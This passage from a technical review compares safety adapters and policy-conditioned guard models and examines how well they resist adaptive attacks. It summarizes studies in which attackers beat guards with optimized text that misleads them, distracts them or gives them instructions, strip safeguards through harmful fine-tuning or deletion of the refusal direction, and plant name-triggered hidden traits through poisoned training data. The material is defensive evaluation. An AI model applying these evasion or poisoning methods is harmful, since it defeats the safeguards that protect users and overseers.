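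The token counts probably exaggerate how much an adapter saves. Putting the policies in the prompt adds about 1,500 tokens to each query, or 1.5 billion for a million queries. But a customer's policy text is the same every time, so if it comes first in the prompt, the server can keep it in the KV cache and skip most of the work of processing it. Generated adapters limit caching, because customers with different adapters can't share a cache even for identical text.

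### New combinations, but no new rules

None of the training masks hid exactly two rules, so Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether the system could handle masks that did. For each of three rules, they had a judge model count the responses in which the 7B model's written reasoning discussed that rule.

| Rules switched off | Misinformation discussed | Privacy discussed | Sexual content discussed |
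|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Switching a rule off with the mask reduced mentions of it by 32–77%, about as well as removing its text from a prompt. The remaining rule was mostly unaffected, although mentions of misinformation rose by a third in the last row. The mask clearly does not switch rules off cleanly, and the table measures what the model discusses, not its final answers.

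Another result suggests that the answers change less than the reasoning. After the first round of training, 90.9% of the 7B model's responses were still safe with the relevant rule off, compared with 80.0% for the original model. If an operator switches off a rule to permit something, the model may still refuse it.

Pathmanathan and Huang did not test any wholly new policies. The network can accept an embedding of any text, but it was trained on only nine. It may have learned to treat each embedding as a label, without learning how a rule's wording relates to the behavior the rule requires. Until someone tests this, an operator should assume that a new rule needs new training data, and that a reworded one might too.

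*COMPASS*, a framework for testing whether chatbots follow an organization's rules, provides a setup that could test this. *COMPASS Gemma-3-4B-it LoRA (Policy-aware LODO SFT)* is a single rank-32 adapter trained on 4,121 answers that fully complied with the policies of seven organizations, including a city government and a travel planner. Its developers held an eighth organization, a telecom company, out of training.

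Requests that fall under several rules at once are another gap. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots on such requests for 30 simulated companies and found an error rate of 33.1%. It warns that testing one policy at a time overestimates compliance. Each Compliance2LoRA prompt came with one relevant policy, so its 97.6% may be too high for requests that involve more.

### Classifiers that receive the policy as text

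An ordinary guard model infers a policy from labelled examples, whereas a policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy itself along with the content to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For example, a gaming forum could give them a rule about posts on cheating and revise the rule whenever it flagged too many posts.

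OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and uses a strict measure, counting an item as correct only if every verdict is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as GPT-5's 43.2%. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. On two public moderation sets, both models had F1 scores of about 83 out of 100 on one and 80 on the other.

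OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI limits this by using small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower reasoning model reviews.

DynaGuard is smaller, with up to 8 billion parameters, and can give its verdict with or without written reasoning. Hoover and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Capital One, trained it on 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules, such as "Do not give discounts". Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. DynaGuard 8B had an F1 of 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. Llama Guard 3, which mainly detects fixed categories of harm, scored 13.1 even though its prompt included the custom rules.

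Training on many different policies seems to matter most. When Hoover and colleagues trained a 4B model on ordinary safety data alone, its F1 on DynaBench rose only from 26.7 to 33.3. Training on their varied policies raised it to 75.4. Compliance2LoRA used only nine policy texts, so its training data was much less varied.

A classifier can also help fix an answer. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard explain which instruction an 8B model had broken, then let the model try again. The model's accuracy at following instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guards gave no improvement.

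OpenGuardrails offers operators less freedom but works faster. In the system that Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe, each request comes with a list of active harm categories and a threshold τ. The guard's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the software turns the model's scores for those two tokens, z, into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

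The model flags the content if this probability is at least τ, so lowering τ makes the filter stricter. One model can therefore serve every combination of categories, with a different strictness for each customer. But the categories come from a list that doesn't include a rule about discounts.

Wang and Li report that 95% of OpenGuardrails' checks finish within 275 milliseconds. Its average F1 is 87.1 on English prompts and 88.5 on English answers. The score on answers is 8 points above the best rival's, but much of that lead comes from one test set, on which OpenGuardrails scored 95.4 and no other guard exceeded 70.5. On the other three sets, its average is only about 2 points higher than that rival's.

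### What reasoning costs

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) describes a 4B model trained to take a list of policies and return a verdict on each. In its automatic mode, the model first predicts whether a policy is hard to apply to the input, and writes out its reasoning only if it is. For testing, the researchers reserved 20 categories of input before writing any policies, so the training data contained no policies for those categories.

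The guards in the comparison ran on the same hardware, four A100 processors. F1 is for the reserved categories, and the times are averages over all the tests.

| Guard | F1 | Seconds per example | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.8 | 3 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 | 199 |
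| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B, prompted | 88.8 | 3.9 | 121 |
| AdaGuard 4B, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard 4B, automatic | 88.2 | 7.5 | 669 |
| AdaGuard 4B, always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 | 1,069 |

Gemma 4 26B, a general model with no special training as a guard, scored highest and was also faster than AdaGuard in automatic mode. AdaGuard's main advantage is its far lower memory use. An operator who already runs a strong general model may do well to try a prompt first.

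Reasoning added only 1.6 points to AdaGuard's F1 and nearly tripled the time per example in automatic mode. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, and made a right verdict wrong in about 17%.

AdaGuard's test is probably easier than a test on an operator's real rules would be. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 73.7 on it and 13.1 on DynaBench. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that AdaGuard's test policies are close to the usual categories of harm. That would make sense, because Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated them from public safety datasets. They acknowledge that AdaGuard still needs testing on policies from real deployments and on badly written ones.

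### Does the verdict depend on the text?

A classifier can receive a policy and still judge mostly by what it learned in training. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by taking content that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36%.

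Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. They conclude that DynaGuard's special training has weakened its ability to apply the rules it is given.

An operator can quickly relax a written policy by deleting a sentence, but the guard may go on blocking the same content. The operator should test each change with examples that the old text forbids and the new text allows.

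Li and colleagues train their guard, LPG, on this kind of change by giving every training example a different list of rules. LPG also shortens its reasoning to ten internal states, which it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. It then writes only a verdict and the numbers of the broken rules.

On one benchmark, the 4B version of LPG was right 96.9% of the time and took 0.6 seconds, while DynaGuard 8B was right 81.7% of the time and took 1.5 seconds. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was barely ahead (72.2% against 71.8%). LPG was trained on data from both benchmarks, so the second result may better show how hard the problem remains.

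### Granite's policy adapter

IBM's policy adapter, part of the Guardian Library, also receives its rule as text, but it runs on the weights of a Granite model that the operator may already be using. The same adapter can serve every customer, and an operator can update a policy by editing a sentence.

In an example from Mellea's documentation, a policy requires hiring managers to avoid questions about age, nationality, graduation year or plans for having children. The scenario describes an interview about technical skills and past projects, and states that the manager asked none of those questions. The adapter returns "Yes", meaning the scenario complies. If the scenario mentioned only that an interview had taken place, the right output would presumably be "Ambiguous".

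A third answer is useful because many real descriptions leave out the deciding fact. The operator then has to decide whether the application should send ambiguous cases to a person, ask for more detail, block them or let them through. A program written for two answers may do one of these by accident.

Operators can also misread a "yes", which means no problem in the policy adapter but a risk in IBM's Guardian Core. The policy adapter returns only a label, so an operator who wants an adjustable threshold can instead give the rule to Guardian Core as a custom criterion.

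With an activated adapter, putting the policy after the conversation lets the server check one cached conversation against many policies, processing only the policy text each time.

### A setting that silently stopped working

An operator might also combine the approaches by fine-tuning a guard on examples from its own field. Jha's *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* (2026) documents how this can disable part of a policy. The base model was Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which returns "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial". Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe or, for a more permissive service, as safe.

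Jha trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 11,272 examples and tested it on 2,275 others.

| | Recall | False positive rate | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "Controversial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1,290 | 863 | 122 |
| With the adapter | 79.3% | 8.6% | 1,191 | 1,084 | 0 |

The adapter did well by the usual measures. It caught 117 harmful items that the base model had missed and missed only 19 that the base model had caught, with almost no extra false alarms. But it never returned "Controversial", so a setting that treats controversial content as safe would still appear in the configuration but no longer have any effect.

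The recall figures don't show this, because they match the verdict counts only if "Controversial" was counted as unsafe. For an operator using the permissive setting, the base model would have blocked 863 of the test items and the adapted model 1,084, an increase of 26% with no change in the settings.

The adapter lost the third verdict because the safety label in its training data had only two values. The adapter in the table changed only the feed-forward matrices, so Jha tested whether that choice mattered by training one adapter that changed only the attention matrices and another that changed all the matrices. Both also lost the third verdict, and the attention-only adapter nearly doubled the false positive rate.

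The same thing could happen to the "Ambiguous" verdict if someone retrained Granite's policy adapter on yes-or-no labels. Counting how often each verdict occurs before and after training would reveal the problem and takes little effort.

### Choosing between them

| | One adapter per combination | Generated adapter | Policy as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | New data and training for every affected adapter | Immediate for switching known rules, otherwise new training | Immediate, but needs testing |
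| Cost per query | Low | Low | Extra tokens, and often a separate check |
| Long policies | No extra cost per query | No extra cost per query | Slower, and probably less accurate |
| Audit trail | Saved adapter and its training data | The same, plus a record of the mask | Saved text, often with reasons or rule numbers |
| Rare rules | Need training examples | Need training examples | Need no examples, but accuracy is uncertain |

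The main weakness of text is that models apply long policies less accurately. Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40, and DynaBench's longest policy has 91. When they labelled their training data, they had GPT-4o check one rule at a time, because general models do that best. An operator can do the same with a long policy, though this takes more checks.

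An auditor may want to know which rules were in force and why the system blocked something. If the policy is a text, the operator can easily keep a record of the rules by saving each version. The reason for a block is less certain. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy it received. LPG gives a rule number, which is easier to verify than a paragraph of reasoning but can also be wrong. An adapter's weights don't identify the rule behind a refusal. Compliance2LoRA's reasoning model may name one, but that is also generated text.

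Text suits rare rules better, because there may be no examples to train an adapter on. In Compliance2LoRA's training data, only 3.6% of the examples concerned self-harm and 3.4% intellectual property. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than ten child safety examples in one public dataset, and very little data on how a chatbot treats competitors, a common business concern.

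Operators still need to check that a text rule works, and rare rules are hard to test as well as to train. A guard that catches all 30 violations in a small test could still miss nearly 10% of violations in use. Difficult cases can also lower accuracy sharply. AdaGuard's F1 for single verdicts fell from 90.0 on easy pairs of input and policy to 63.5 on hard ones.

An operator can postpone the choice by writing the policy in a format that can be used either as text or to train an adapter. Baracaldo and colleagues, at IBM Research, propose a structured text file that both lawyers and programs can read. For each risk, it lists what a reply may and may not contain, how the model should decline, and which error the application should record after a violation. The operator can give this file to a guard such as Granite Guardian, or use IBM's tools to generate artificial prompts and compliant replies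 from it and train an adapter on them.

The file's version history also shows which definition of a rule produced which training data. IBM needed such a record when auditors certified its development of Granite under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. An operator could start with the text, track which rules come up most often, and train adapters for those once their wording stops changing.

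## Do safety adapters withstand adaptive attackers and further fine-tuning?

Safety adapters probably don't withstand a determined attacker, though hardly anyone has tested this directly. Most tests use fixed lists of harmful requests. Similar defences did worse, often much worse, when researchers attacked them with prompts or training runs designed to defeat them. Someone who has the model's weights can leave the adapter off instead of trying to defeat it.

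### Four kinds of access

A user who can only send prompts has the least control. The operator chooses the weights and decides when each adapter runs, so every kind of safety adapter can help against this user, who has to find wording that the adapter handles wrongly. If the base model and the adapter are public, as IBM's are, the user can search for such wording on their own computer, where nobody limits or records the attempts. With a checking adapter, a prompt that passes the check must still get a harmful answer from the model.

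When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider, the provider can correct the customer's adapter or merge a safety adapter after each round of training. It can also run a checking adapter on the original base model, which the customer's training can't affect, but that model then has to process the conversation again. If the provider merges the safety adapter before the customer's training, that training can weaken it like any other part of the model.

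An operator may also download an adapter that its supplier trained to cause harm. In this case the operator controls everything else and can test, correct or delete the file. A digital signature helps only a little, because it proves who published the adapter, not that it is safe. The hard part is noticing the problem, especially if the harmful behaviour appears only in response to a particular trigger.

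Someone who holds the weights can leave an adapter off, subtract a merged one if they have a copy of it, or train the model further. No adapter can prevent this, so any protection has to come from the base model's resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that repairs such as Safe LoRA depend on a provider controlling the fine-tuning.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

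Suppose a model refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests on a fixed list. An attacker can study the three that worked and reword other requests in the same way, so the 3% success rate is not much help in estimating how long that attacker would need to get those other requests answered.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the model. Some adaptive attackers searched for better wording, and others trained a separate model to write attacks for each target. On both models tested, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed attacks against every type of defence.

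An optimized attack can also be too easy to withstand if researchers optimized it against the wrong model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a sounder design. The researchers optimize the text of one attack against the original model and reuse it on every fine-tuned version, which imitates an attacker who knows nothing about the added training. They run three other attacks from scratch against each version. For each method, they train three adapters with different random seeds and report the average and the spread.

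Tests of fine-tuning have the same weakness if they use only one training setup. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied the learning rate in attacks on Vaccine and Booster, two methods that prepare a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Across four settings, the attack success rate was 66–70% for Vaccine and 76–93% for Booster. Testing Booster only at its most favourable setting would have understated its highest attack success rate by 17 points.

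The order of fine-tuning tasks can matter even more. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same three harmless tasks in all six possible orders, and the final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The random seed mattered much less, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points.

### A sound test

A test that supports a claim of robustness would need:

- **An informed attacker.** The attacker knows the adapter, its threshold and when it runs, and attacks the whole system. An attack counts only if the user ends up with harmful help.
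- **A stated budget.** The report of the test gives the number of prompts, training runs or hours of computing that the attacker could use.
- **Varied training.** The attacker tries several learning rates, seeds and task orders, with harmless, mixed and harmful data.
- **Two ways of scoring.** A judge model rates the answers as well as a keyword search, and people read a sample.
- **Measures of usefulness.** The researchers report task scores and over-refusal next to the attack success rate.
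- **Retesting.** The operator repeats the test after any change to the base model, an adapter, its strength or the combination in use.

The search budget matters because a small search can easily miss a weakness. If one in ten training setups defeats a defence, a test with a single random setup has a 90% chance of missing the weakness. Testing 40 random setups lowers that chance to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

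The attacked model should also remain useful. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that preserve at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they removed this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B they found had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18%, down from 59%. A model that damaged may comply with every request but give little practical help.

### Guards under optimized attack

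The broadest attack results are for stand-alone guards. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guards on over 100,000 examples drawn from real policies in fields such as finance, law and education. It then attacked the five most advanced guards by adding text to harmful examples that all five had flagged. The added text misled the guard about risk categories, distracted it with another task or gave it instructions. Software refined this text using feedback from a model.

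| Guard | Flagged examples that passed after the attack |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

Accuracy without an attack would not have predicted this ranking, since Granite Guardian 5B had a slightly higher average F1 than WildGuard across the 12 test areas (0.75 against 0.72). On examples based on the EU's AI Act, the guards withstood attacks better when the example involved a banned practice than when it involved a less strictly regulated risk.

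These figures are for the guard alone. The success rate against a complete system would probably be lower, because the altered request would also have to get a harmful answer from the chat model, and the added text might confuse that model too. Kang and colleagues also tested an older version of Granite Guardian than the current 4.1, and they did not test any of IBM's adapters. But IBM's jailbreak detector was not specifically trained to catch several kinds of disguised attack, so there is little reason to expect it to resist them well.

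Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a refusal adapter starting from known concept directions. It reduced the success rate of an attack that uses optimized nonsense text by only about a third.

### Fine-tuning after a repair

Operators often update a model many times, but most studies of repairs cover only one round of fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) criticizes Safe LoRA and several other methods on these grounds.

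Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closest to testing a repair over several rounds of fine-tuning. They applied Safe LoRA after each of three tasks, with mixed results. But they had trained all three adapters before applying any correction, so each later adapter was trained on an uncorrected model and then added to a corrected one. A real customer would train the corrected model, and that training might undo the repair.

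Changing the settings didn't reliably help, apart from the near-total correction at a threshold of 1. With one task order on Mistral, the attack success rate was 77.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3 and 77.5% at 0.5. On Llama 3, the rate was 36.5% after correcting just the ten most suspicious matrices and 38.3% with no repair.

Training on refusals in every round protected the models much better. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples, 70% of them refusals of harmful requests, into the data for each task. Attacks on the final Mistral model succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% without these examples, and the model's task scores hardly changed. But it also refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 13.0% for the original model. On Llama 3, false refusals on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. All these tests used fixed requests, so they don't show whether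 the refusals would survive an adaptive attacker.

SafeMERGE, SafeGene and TRACE all merge the safety adapter after task training, and their main tests do not cover further training after the merge. TRACE does train its adapter on a model that keeps getting worse, which may prepare it for damage from several rounds of fine-tuning. For now, a provider would do better to train the unmerged task model further, then merge and test again, than to assume that an earlier merge will still work after more training.

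The developers acknowledge some of these gaps. Hsu and colleagues warn that Safe LoRA's transparency could help future attackers adapt to it. Attackers might, for example, exploit its cosine test, which ignores an update's sign. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene only on single text messages, and list multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages and software tool use as open problems.

Comparisons between repairs also need repeating. *CSULoRA* tested several of them on the same data, but with only one seed and one learning rate, and changing either might change the ranking. On Llama 3.2 3B, AlignGuard-LoRA, which tries to limit safety damage during training, had an attack success rate of 71.5%, worse than the 60.6% for plain LoRA. RESTA reduced the rate to 5.2% but left the model worse at following instructions than before any fine-tuning.

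### Screening an adapter by its weights

Operators might want to check whether a downloaded adapter is bad before running it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether this is possible using 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten were ordinary adapters trained on preferred answers from a public dataset. For 14 others, Paul reversed the preferences in DPO training, so the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers.

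The method examines the singular values of the adapter's product BA, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. One of the features is the stable rank:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_r²) / s₁²

Here s₁ is the largest singular value. An adapter with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates, while one with values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. Paul also compared each adapter's main directions with those of an average ordinary adapter, then trained a simple classifier on all these features.

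The classifier perfectly separated the ordinary adapters from the bad ones (an AUC of 1.00). It also perfectly separated adapters trained towards harm from those trained towards unhelpfulness. Across 24 of the adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Models with adapters trained towards harm complied with 26.6% of these requests on average, compared with 11.2% for models with ordinary adapters.

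The classifier may have succeeded partly by recognizing the training method, because the ordinary adapters were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the 14 bad ones with DPO. A harmless adapter trained with DPO would have been a useful control. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters.

The classifier also failed on adapters that Paul built without training, from differences in the model's internal states. It rated every one as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters made the model write incoherent text, so an attacker would have had little use for them. Still, a malicious supplier can choose the training method, and Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO adapters is reliable only for DPO adapters. A bad score is still a reason to investigate, but the model needs to be tested with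 the adapter on even when the score is good.

As Safe LoRA's poor result against one malicious adapter suggests, correcting a suspicious file isn't a reliable alternative either.

### Training data that seems harmless by itself

A careful test of one dataset can miss an effect that appears only when that dataset is combined with another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), using LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B. They told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never responded in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

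The clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the original 5,000, the name and the number task always occur together, so training could link German to either. The clean lists have the same task without the name and without any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

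L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

The training data contain p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. If p = 5,000 and the constants take the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

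The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on the scoring of simple tasks, paired with a system prompt that asked it to cheat. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that system prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When these examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a standard safety test would have detected almost nothing.

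A provider that screens each customer's file separately could therefore approve data that becomes harmful in the final mixture. Adding clean examples, a common precaution, may sometimes make the problem worse. Keeping the adapter small did not prevent the effect in the German experiment on a Gemma model, where it appeared at every rank from 1 to 64.

Providers should test the finished model and include prompts that resemble the training data. They could also remove names, tags and templates that reveal each example's source. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, but they haven't tested this as a defence against an attacker. Their language experiments used two small models and data they constructed, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in ordinary fine-tuning.

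### When the attacker holds the weights

TamperBench comes closest to a standard test for this situation. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, running a 40-trial search for each combination. They reported each model's highest StrongREJECT score among attacks that left it useful, and every model exceeded 0.74 out of 1. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples that also taught the model to respond to jailbreaks.

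Five of the 21 models had extra training intended to make their safeguards more robust. The best of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before being attacked, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Larger models seem no safer. In a smaller test, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, and the 8B version reached 0.83.

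Some defences helped against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, Booster with carefully chosen settings reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every version they tried. Such a defence might be worthwhile for a provider that limits its customers' training, but not for a developer who publishes the weights.

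TamperBench included no detachable safety adapters, only defences built into the weights.

Training on refusals may weaken one known attack, which deletes the refusal direction from the model's internal states. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, the attack removed 69% of refusals on the original Llama 3, but only 6% after repeated training on refusals. They caution that another direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals, and an attacker could still fine-tune the model.

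*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even tampering attacks with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also finds that developers of most leading open-weight models report no tampering tests, and it identifies only OpenAI's gpt-oss as having adversarial fine-tuning results from before release.

### Which designs have faced which tests

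The table covers the main tests of each design, including those by other researchers. "Mixed" means ordinary training data with some harmful examples.

| Design | Attack by prompt | Fine-tuning before the adapter or repair | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stand-alone guards | Optimized attacks | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| IBM's jailbreak detector | Fixed prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
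| Apple's side network | Fixed prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refusal adapter from concept directions | Optimized nonsense text | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safe LoRA | Fixed prompts | Harmless, mixed and harmful data | Partly tested |
| CSULoRA | Fixed prompts | Mixed data | Not tested |
| RESTA | Fixed prompts | Harmless, mixed and harmful data | Not tested |
| SafeMERGE | Fixed prompts | Harmless data | Not tested |
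| SafeGene | Fixed prompts | Harmless data | Not tested |
| TRACE | Fixed prompts | Mixed and harmful data | Not tested |

The jailbreak detector and the side network both use the base model's internal states, which fine-tuning can shift. An operator who attaches either one to a fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that its published accuracy still applies.

The main tests of CSULoRA, SafeMERGE, SafeGene and TRACE don't measure over-refusal. Djuhera and colleagues checked SafeMERGE's results with a second judge model, which guards against errors by one judge but not against an attacker who changes the prompts. The last column would be the easiest to fill in, because the task data, safety adapters and test prompts already exist. Researchers would only have to fine-tune each repaired model once more and measure it again.
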